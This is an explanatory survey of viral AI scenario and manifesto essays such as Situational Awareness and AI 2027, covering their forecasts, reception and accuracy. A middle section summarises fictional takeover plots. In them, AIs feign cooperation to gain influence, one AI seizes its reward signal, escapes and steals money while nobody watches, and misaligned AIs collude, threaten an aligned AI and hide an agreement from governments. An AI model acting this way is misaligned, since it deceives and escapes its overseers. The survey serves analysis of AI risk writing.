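# Viral self-published AI scenarios and manifesto essays since 2024

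## What counts as a viral AI scenario or manifesto essay?

Since June 2024, people who work in or near the artificial intelligence industry have self-published a series of long documents online about what AI will do over the next few years. A few of them reached readers far outside the industry. The series began with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page collection of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT). In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a story with dated events about how AI might overtake human ability. In 2026 a start-up founder, an investment research firm and the heads of AI companies published similar documents.

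"Viral" has no agreed threshold. In its profile of Aschenbrenner, Fortune writes that long essays on AI risk usually disappear after a brief debate on forums such as LessWrong, a website popular with people who worry about AI safety. His *Situational Awareness* spread further. Investors and national security officials passed it around, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. The working test is therefore whether a document spread beyond the community where it first circulated. The evidence is mostly press coverage and audience counts, which are coarse. A view on X, the social network, means that a post appeared on a screen, and a unique visitor is one browser or device that opened a website, so neither figure shows that anyone read the text. This limit also applies to the 73 million views that one essay had on X within days, a number that even New York Magazine treats with caution in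 its column *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026).

### Scenarios, forecasts and manifesto essays

A scenario is a step-by-step story of one possible future, with dates and events. For example, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. In the extracts that a reader posted to LessWrong, US unemployment has just reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

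A forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or when to expect it, that someone can later score. For example, the asset manager Aberdeen Investments, in its *Global Macro Research*, gives a 15% probability over three years that AI spending collapses and drags the United States into a recession, with unemployment up two percentage points. A single forecast like this is hard to refute because unlikely things do happen, but if a forecaster makes a hundred of them at 15%, anyone can check whether about fifteen come true. Aberdeen also added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs", modelled on the Citrini memo. The probabilities of its scenarios add up to more than 100% because it no longer treats them as mutually exclusive, since several shocks could occur within the same three years.

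A manifesto essay is a long essay that argues for a view of AI's future and for what should be done about it. The prime example is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that human-level AI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and that the United States must protect its AI laboratories from Chinese theft and win the race that follows. Like most manifesto essays, it includes forecasts and short scenario passages, but they are there to support the argument.

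Scenarios can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. "Unemployment passes 10% by June 2028 and shares fall by 38%" may feel more believable than "unemployment passes 10% by June 2028", since the extra detail makes a better story. But it cannot be more probable, because every future in which both things happen is also one in which unemployment passes 10%.

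### The shared vocabulary

Most of these documents center on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Authors define it differently. Aschenbrenner measures progress by school level. By his account, OpenAI's models went from a preschooler's ability (GPT-2) to a smart high-schooler's (GPT-4) in four years, and he expects another jump of that size by 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the most exact definition in these documents: a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do whatever a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A system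 might well meet other authors' definitions of AGI but not Amodei's, so predicted arrival dates are not directly comparable.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several authors expect it to result from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. In Aschenbrenner's version, hundreds of millions of AGIs take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

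Aschenbrenner measures such gains in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. Each OOM is a tenfold increase, so the five or more OOMs he assigns to that single year amount to a gain of at least 100,000 times. For ordinary progress, he estimates about half an OOM (a factor of about 3.2) a year from more computing power and another half from better algorithms. Together these make a gain of about tenfold a year, or about ten-thousandfold over four years. He then adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

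Other terms describe progress toward AGI. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. A superhuman coder, a milestone in *AI 2027*, is an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply.

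The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, and the median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2030. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known work in the genre, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The title is easy to misread as the year by which they thought AGI more likely than not.

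### What "self-published" covers

A self-published document is one that its authors release themselves, whether on a personal or company website, in a Substack newsletter, as an article on X or as a PDF. Books, journal papers and newspaper columns do not count, because an editor or referee decides whether they appear. Self-published work can still be reviewed. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies and AIs to explore how events might unfold. But authors who self-publish choose their own reviewers, and those reviewers cannot stop publication.

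Some cases are borderline. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, posted *Something Big Is Happening* on X, and Fortune later ran a shortened version as a commentary piece. The essay counts because he published it himself first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released *An Alien Mind* on OpenAI's website, so it had a large company's backing. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting a sudden break with the past. It is not strictly self-published, but it belongs with the others as the best-known essay on the opposite side.

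Lengths are approximate because different people counted different editions. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) puts that work at 50,000 words, and *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (EDRM) puts Amodei's hopeful 2024 essay at 14,000. For its darker sequel, the word count comes from the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) and the page count from *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026). The figure for Shumer comes from a critical newsletter post, *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*; accounts of when Shumer posted differ by a day. *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) dates the Citrini memo to Sunday, 22 February, and describes it as a "self-published work of fiction". The date of Pachocki's essay comes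 from *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays* (Parekh, 2026).

| Document | Date | Author | Length | Where published | Type and main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | 165 pages, 50,000 words | Own website, PDF | Manifesto essay: prediction and recommendation |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Amodei | 28 pages, 14,000 words | Own website | Manifesto essay: hopeful prediction |
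| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | One scenario with two endings, plus supplements | Own website, PDF | Scenario: prediction |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | April 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Long essay | Knight Institute website | Manifesto essay: counter-argument |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | 26 January 2026 | Amodei | 38 pages, 20,000 words | Own website | Manifesto essay: warning and recommendation |
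| *Something Big Is Happening* | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Shumer | 5,000 words | X, own website | Manifesto essay: warning |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | 22 February 2026 | Citrini Research and Shah | Long blog post | Substack | Scenario: warning |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Larsen and colleagues | One scenario plus 17 supplements | Own website, PDF | Scenario: recommendation |
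| *An Alien Mind* | 6 September 2026 | Pachocki | Essay | OpenAI website | Manifesto essay: warning and recommendation |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | November 2026 | Amodei | Essay | Online | Manifesto essay: recommendation |

### Predicting, warning and recommending

The last column matters because each aim calls for a different test. A prediction turns out right or wrong when its date arrives. A warning describes what may happen unless people act, so it can look mistaken if people heed it. A recommendation is judged by whether the plan would achieve its goals and what drawbacks it would have.

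The AI Futures Project has used the scenario form both to predict and to recommend. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation." In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) instead recommend a plan in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. They say they do not expect this to happen, but they do predict what would follow if governments did adopt it. Nobody can score that conditional forecast unless governments adopt the plan.

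Elsewhere, the essays' own labels are a poor guide. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, says "we're not making predictions", only reporting what has already happened to people in the industry. Yet Shumer also predicts that the same upheaval will reach law, finance, medicine and other fields, citing AI developers' estimates of one to five years, and adds that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026. Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, likewise offers "a scenario, not a prediction". That disclaimer fits better, since the stated purpose is to prepare readers for an unlikely but severe outcome.

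Amodei's essays are harder to classify. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood" about the risks, and that he wants to "jolt people awake", which is the language of warning. But he also puts a "very strong chance" on powerful AI arriving within a few years. So he forecasts the arrival of the technology but does not state how likely the harms are. In the earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defended detail by arguing that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even if most of the particulars turn out wrong. That is a reasonable aim for an essay, but it means readers cannot hold every sentence to the standard of a forecast and have to judge each one separately.

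### Why the genre grew after 2024

There are three possible explanations, and the evidence for each is uneven. One is that people who had worked inside AI companies began to write for outsiders. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and *Situational Awareness* appeared two months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had also worked at OpenAI, and the team lists that experience among its sources. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. Aschenbrenner says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, and an AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had packaged what was already widely believed inside the leading laboratories. Insider backgrounds plausibly gave these documents authority, but they cannot explain the February 2026 essays by Shumer and Citrini. Shumer builds products on other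 companies' models and says he has almost no influence over their direction, and Citrini had taken little part in the debates on LessWrong.

The platforms may also explain the essays' reach. X carried all 5,000 words of Shumer's essay, and Citrini already had the top-ranked finance newsletter on Substack, so a long text could go straight to a large audience. This is an inference from where the essays appeared, and nobody has measured how far they would have spread elsewhere. It also doesn't fit Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project, who published on websites they had built for the purpose.

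Fast progress in AI is the best-supported explanation, at least for why the essays were written. Shumer says his essay grew out of watching new models write, test and correct whole applications without help. Amodei points to strong engineers who now hand almost all their coding to AI. These accounts are better evidence of why people wrote the essays than of why strangers shared them. The most direct evidence on sharing comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's timing was perfect even if the details were wrong, because Washington and Silicon Valley were already worrying about China. Bloomberg similarly reported that investors had been through several waves of AI-related selling before the Citrini memo appeared. However, progress alone does not seem to be enough. Parekh compared the essays of American laboratory leaders with statements from China and concluded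 that the Chinese are not writing the same essays, although they too are building and releasing AI.

Early works in the genre also prompted new ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, Larsen and colleagues presented *AI 2040* as the hopeful counterpart to *AI 2027*, and Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* as a companion to his earlier essay. The scenario form is older than these works. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story of AI's future on LessWrong, where few people outside the field would have seen it.

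## What did the short AI takeover stories on forums and blogs contribute?

The long scenarios grew out of much shorter stories that AI safety researchers wrote for one another, mostly on LessWrong and personal websites. The stories describe AI takeovers, in which AI systems gain control over society and people cannot take it back. Later authors reused their plots and the method Daniel Kokotajlo used to construct his 2021 story, which also earned him a reputation for foresight before *AI 2027* appeared.

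### Losing control by degrees

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong. He thought the usual picture, one malicious AI that surprises its makers, was probably wrong, and described two ways many AI systems could go wrong together.

The gradual way begins with machine learning, which tries a vast number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. It is better at lowering the number of reported crimes, for example, than at preventing crime. Christiano imagines automated police forces that suppress complaints, and companies that profit by manipulating customers. At first people notice and correct the measures. As the economy grows more complex, automated systems take over the correcting, and they too pursue measurable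 targets. Meanwhile people are getting richer, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The sudden way starts from the fact that training rewards good performance, whatever the motive. An AI that seeks influence for its own sake will perform well in order to gain it. Tests may not catch such an AI, because if engineers give more responsibility to AIs that seem cooperative, an uncooperative AI does best by seeming cooperative. These systems make themselves useful until society could not recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and the AIs no longer have a reason to behave. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason for hope was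 that engineers improve systems in small steps, and might reach one that roughly does the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote that people seemed to find Christiano's "tales of doom" helpful, but that the tales lacked dates, durations and numbers. His own story, written for a workshop, included all three. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023 as its continuation, and so on. He and his co-authors later used much the same method for *AI 2027*. He argued that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold.

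The published part of *What 2026 looks like* stops before any takeover. In 2024 AIs pursue the wrong goals only in clumsy ways. For example, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations starts stalling, and its developers fix the reward. In 2025 researchers stage tests in which some AIs press a button to "kill all humans", but hardly anyone is shocked because other tests give the opposite result. By 2026 AI assistants work, and AI propaganda has split the internet into rival territories and left many Western governments gridlocked. In a later comment on the post, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 ended in an AI takeover. He thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be 20 or more years away had accepted the story without seeing where it led. He had stopped partly because he found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about.

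### One AI or several

The essayist Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) follows a takeover by a single AI through to the end, with section headings that run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". A researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine overnight experiment that trains a system to maximise reward on a wide range of tasks. The system develops a concept of itself as an agent. It then reads an old web page about an AI called Clippy that turns on its makers, and assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being that AI.

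That tiny probability matters because an AI in Clippy's position could seize control of its own reward signal, and the system calculates an enormous payoff for doing so. If the payoff were a billion times the usual reward, a 0.001% chance of it would be worth ten thousand ordinary rewards. The system therefore increasingly chooses what Clippy would do, and each such choice raises its estimate of the probability that it is Clippy.

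The AI escapes the company's computers, steals money, takes over other machines and builds a more capable successor. It moves fast because it cannot tell whether anyone has noticed the escape, though a slow, stealthy approach would have had better odds if nobody had. People miss chances to stop it for mundane reasons. The experiment is too small to trigger the reporting rules, and nobody is watching at three in the morning. Researchers investigating the strange activity get caught up in online attacks. A heavily supervised government AI does raise the alarm, but the managers who read its warning lack the authority to act and rerun the analysis to be sure. Parts of the internet shut down about a week after the escape, too late to matter. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has a longer timeline. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, named Clymer as a forerunner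 in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a post on Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by Steven Veld that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, opens with a four-way race in early 2027. It borrows companies and AIs from *AI 2027* and adds new ones. The company OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-4, while its competitor Elaris Labs has an aligned one, Elara-3. The public and the government are more alert than in *AI 2027*, partly because of a fatal AI failure in a hospital, and the White House orders Agent-4 shut down.

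The order fails because Agent-4 also has a foothold at DeepCent, a Chinese company. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, expects to lose to the Americans, who have more computing power, so it agrees to cooperate. Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor then threaten Elara-3 with an immediate attack, though they prefer a deal because they would probably lose a fight. The AIs jointly persuade governments to sign an arms control treaty that a new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce. Consensus-1's design also includes an agreement, hidden from governments, that shares resources with the misaligned AIs.

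In the comments, one reader objected that Agent-4 could not prove its strength to Elara-3 without revealing weapons it needed to hide. Veld replied for the AI Futures Project that the misaligned AIs would otherwise strike at once, leaving Elara-3 no time to disarm them. Another reader doubted that Elara-3 would be aligned at all, and Veld acknowledged being more optimistic about alignment than most of the team. Much of the plot depends on Elara-3 being aligned, since otherwise no AI would bargain with the others on humanity's behalf.

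In all four plots that have been described here, nobody sets out to build a hostile AI.

In these stories, wrong goals arise as a by-product of training, and the warnings that reach people are ambiguous, late or easy to explain away. The stories differ more in how many AIs there are and how fast events move. With a single AI, as in Gwern's story, the outcome depends on whether that system is safe. In Veld's, one safe AI may not be enough, because unsafe ones can extract concessions from it. Speed also affects which remedies could work, since a country could have years to respond to Christiano's slow decline but almost no time to respond to Gwern's week-long takeover.

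### What short stories do well, and how far they travelled

Christiano's post takes about ten minutes to read and rests on two mechanisms, so a critic can accept one and attack the other. Christiano warned that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", and his post has almost no dates or figures. That leaves little to get wrong, but it also means nobody can score the post for accuracy.

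Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is short enough to read in one sitting, but it is harder to check because it links to a large number of technical papers. In the LessWrong comments, one reader argued that a link about MuZero, a game-playing AI, did not support the claim attached to it, and another defended the link. A third called the links a "Gish Gallop", the debating trick of burying an opponent under more arguments than anyone can answer. Others replied that giving evidence for each step of a single argument is different, which seems right, though the evidence still takes just as long to check. Even a reader who knew most of the cited ideas could not work out how the fictional system was built.

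Most readers of these stories were already interested in AI. Gwern's page lists discussions on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, two Reddit communities and Hacker News, a site for programmers. Christiano's post also influenced other authors, which is easier to trace than influence on the public. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long formal analysis, cites Christiano in a list of writers on the danger that includes Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What 2026 looks like* found its wider audience years later, once readers could compare it with events.

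### How *What 2026 looks like* held up

In February 2025 Jonny Spicer, a LessWrong user, extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the story and graded them. The yearly figures in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) add up to 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The post's own totals of eight partly right or ambiguous and six wrong are an adding error.) The share that were fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Spicer found the technical claims generally more accurate than those about society.

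Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, a member of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Graders also disagreed about the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Spicer ranked it among the most impressive, but Clara Collier (2026) counted it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, and Kokotajlo accepted that.

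The interview covers more of what he got right. In 2021 he expected chatbots to start writing notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in "bureaucracies" of several AIs that check one another. Developers now call these techniques chain of thought and agent frameworks. He also predicted that by 2025 running models for longer would matter more than making them bigger, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. Collier thought these two predictions were nearly right.

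His errors were mostly about institutions. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected propaganda to split the internet into separate technical systems for left and right, which has not happened, and he told Collier that he had "basically missed" on this. He thought AI would master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 through the same methods that would produce agents. A strong Diplomacy AI arrived in 2022, and agents came instead from training on coding, mathematics and web research.

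This is a strong record for a story written in 2021, and Kokotajlo's colleagues cited it. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. *Introducing Plan A*, published on the same blog in 2026, again credited him with "eerie accuracy". A summary of *AI 2027* reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel lists "previous forecasting successes" among the scenario's sources. Collier found parts of *AI 2027* implausible but said the earlier story's accuracy made them harder to dismiss.

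Asked by Collier how much the record of his 2021 story should count, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* is easier to get right because it looks fewer years ahead, but harder because it covers more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion. The 2021 story also stops before the takeover, so its success is little evidence about whether AIs would seize power. Its weakest predictions concern how society reacts, on which every takeover plot depends. There is no good comparison group either. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021, and Spicer noted that a direct comparison would require grading other forecasters by the same rules. Without one, it is hard to separate skill from luck, and Kokotajlo credits luck for some of the exact years.

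### Scenarios written in reply to *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project planned prizes to encourage stories that competed with *AI 2027*, and one such story appeared on LessWrong within three days of the scenario's release. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) kept most of the technical assumptions but changed the politics, starting with a fall in share prices in mid-2025. Yitz offered it as a semi-plausible counter to the idea that the original outcome was inevitable, and explained that "optimistic" was partly a joke because much of what happens in the story is horrific. Kokotajlo joined the discussion, but the post received only 13 points, against 697 for the *AI 2027* announcement.

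Other replies also focused on politics. The *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows the original's race towards superintelligence until early 2028, but expects at least one event frightening enough to bring heavy regulation and something close to a ban. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* treats the ending in which the race continues as the only realistic one, and describes the ending in which humanity slows down as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". Veld's scenario prompted the same dispute. One reader expected the public to forget a fatal AI failure within days. Veld had written a much stronger reaction into the scenario, but considered that a serious possibility too.

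The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took a more formal approach. It consulted independent experts and exchanged informal feedback with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. It then published several scenarios to show policymakers how different assumptions about progress and the concentration of power lead to different problems. Each scenario is told year by year and has more than one possible ending. Some of the Centre's team had done foresight work in the EU before, so the blog stories were at most one influence on the format.

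## What does Situational Awareness argue?

*Situational Awareness* has no plot or characters, unlike the takeover stories. Aschenbrenner meant each chapter to stand on its own, but together they form a chain in which most claims need an earlier one:

1. By 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. Such models could then automate AI research and speed it up enormously.
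3. Superintelligence will follow by the end of the decade.
4. The leading American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China can take them.
5. As the race intensifies, the US government will end up with some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
6. Superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so the free world must stay ahead of China.

The opening claim matters most, because the others would be much less urgent if it were wrong by twenty years. Aschenbrenner also describes AGI more loosely, as models that are as smart as experts and can work alongside people as colleagues. But the automated researcher matters more to the argument, because it would start the intelligence explosion.

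### Counting the OOMs

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as one order of magnitude (OOM), the same as using ten times as many chips.

For computing power, Situational Awareness relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimates that the computing used for leading models grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year over a decade and a half. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chip improvement, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best, so most of the growth came from more spending. For algorithms, the best data come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by about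 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars, and the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their own figures.

Together the two trends give a gain of four OOMs, or 10,000-fold, between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2027, but Aschenbrenner's headline figure is five OOMs, or about 100,000-fold. He thinks computing power is very likely to grow by two OOMs by the end of 2027, using a cluster of chips that costs tens of billions of dollars. He calls a gain closer to three OOMs, from a cluster costing more than $100 billion, only plausible. His best guess for algorithms is two OOMs, so he needs the more expensive cluster to reach five.

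| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Trend rates over four years | Aschenbrenner's range for 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs |
| Gain in effective compute | about 30,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times |

Situational Awareness gives a very wide range, but its comparison with the past matters more, because it argues that a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is coming. At the trend rates, the new jump would be slightly smaller than the lowest estimate of the old one. The old jump also included a one-time gain. GPT-2 was a small experiment, and a year later OpenAI could train GPT-3 on roughly 100 times as much computing by moving to an entire data centre. After GPT-4 this was no longer possible, and each larger model needed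 a new and much bigger cluster. A shortfall of half an order of magnitude is small beside the uncertainty in the estimates, but the headline figure assumes that spending grows faster than the long-term trend.

### Unhobbling, the step that carries the conclusion

More effective compute makes a better base model, but Aschenbrenner argues that models also have latent abilities that obvious handicaps keep them from using. He calls removing these handicaps "unhobbling". One method is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helped turn raw text predictors into chatbots. Another is to let the model reason through a problem in steps before answering. A third is to give it tools and "scaffolding", software that lets it plan a task, act and check the result. He expects such changes to turn chatbots into agents that resemble "drop-in" remote workers by 2027.

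Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling off the graph on which he adds up the orders of magnitude, so the 100,000-fold figure does not include it. But his conclusion depends on it more than on the growth in effective compute, which has the most data behind it. If effective compute grew 10,000-fold but models could still only answer one message at a time, the result would be an excellent chatbot that could not run a research project for a week, and humans would still do AI research. If effective compute grew only 1,000-fold, the bottom of his range, but unhobbling worked, models might still automate a good deal of research.

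In 2024 the case for unhobbling rested mainly on how much existing techniques had already helped. Aschenbrenner expected models to get more processing time when answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, lists this among his forecasts with dates and judges that most of those about technology and infrastructure had held up.

### Four technical objections

Aschenbrenner argues that each order-of-magnitude increase in effective compute has brought a predictable improvement in AI models, and infers that a similar increase will bring a similar improvement again. This doesn't assume that training a model on 10,000 times as much effective compute makes it 10,000 times as capable, and it doesn't require a unit for measuring capability on that scale, which nobody has agreed on. His example is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best models solved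 about 5% in 2021, about 50% a year later and more than 90% by 2024, far ahead of what professional forecasters had expected. These results show that betting against the trend was a mistake, but not that the next jump will take models from passing exams to doing a job, because no exam measures months of independent work.

The comparisons with school ages are loose too, and Aschenbrenner himself calls them "difficult and flawed". GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, could write a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes but had trouble counting to five, unlike a typical preschooler. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on standard tests but still failed at things they find easy. A defender can drop these comparisons and ask whether a model can do an AI researcher's work, which takes place almost entirely on a computer. That question is much clearer, and a model could do the work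 while remaining bad at many other things. But without the school-age comparisons, the OOM count no longer implies any particular level of ability in 2027. The closest evidence in 2024 was another exam, GPQA, made up of difficult science questions. The best model scored about 60%, and people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%.

Aschenbrenner treats limited training data as a serious obstacle and writes that progress would plateau without a new approach. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, holds more than 100 trillion, but only about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the gains almost disappear after about 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner argues that models learn inefficiently. A model skims a mathematics textbook, while a student can learn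 far more by working through it slowly. Training methods that let models practise, or generate their own data, might therefore get much more out of limited text. The argument is reasonable, but the laboratories were not publishing their results, so readers in 2024 had to rely on insiders' confidence for much of it.

Electricity and money also limit the growth of computing power. Aschenbrenner expected power to hold back the American build-out more than chips would, but argued that the country could greatly expand its supply, partly with gas from the Marcellus shale. That may work for a few years. But if computing power keeps growing by half an OOM a year and its cost grows at the same rate, a $100 billion cluster in 2027 would be followed by a $1 trillion cluster in 2029 and a $10 trillion one in 2031, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Cheaper chips would only delay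 the end of the trend. The argument is therefore strongest if AI starts automating research before spending has to level off.

### From automated research to a national project

In the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects, automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That is five orders of magnitude at the old rate of 0.5 a year. The main difficulty is that researchers need to run experiments, which require scarce chips, so a laboratory with a million times as many researchers and the same computers would not make discoveries a million times faster.

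In a letter to his hedge fund's investors on 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner estimated the size of this limit. He told them to expect full superintelligence in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, he concedes that AI researchers may write 50 times as much code while running only about twice as many experiments. He estimates that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI overall 1.5 to 2 times as fast. For 2027, his fund's model projects between two and six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three.

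Three years of progress in one is a large acceleration, but well short of a decade in one. The figures are not directly comparable, because Aschenbrenner doesn't expect AI to replace most human AI researchers until the end of 2027, and the essay's decade in a year comes after that. He expects a further boost from 2028, when AI would help to design chips and robots would help to build data centres. If the AI arrives on time, this would loosen the limits on computing power and electricity.

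The political claims start from how easily others could copy the technology. Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories are handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". The secrets worth stealing are the algorithms and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He thinks securing both against a determined state will take an immense effort. He also thinks reliably controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could be catastrophic.

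Aschenbrenner concludes from this that no start-up can handle superintelligence, and he predicts that the government will move the final stage of the work into secure facilities. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* identifies three conditions for his version of a government takeover: rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that people can still control. The third is a problem for his argument, because if control fails, winning the race gives the United States a dangerous system before anyone else has one. Better security is easier to defend on its own, because the laboratories' secrets would be worth protecting even if AGI took until 2040. Some of his former allies objected that talk of a race could help cause one.

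### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner wrote about security and control after working on both. According to Fortune, he was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to steer AI systems far smarter than people.

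OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the company. He believes he was fired over a memo that described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The security chapter of Situational Awareness continues an argument he had already been having with the company. The superalignment team dissolved within weeks of his departure, after both its leaders left.

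When Situational Awareness came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm of the same name. Its backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies likely to profit from the AI build-out, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bet against industries that might fall behind. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October of that year.

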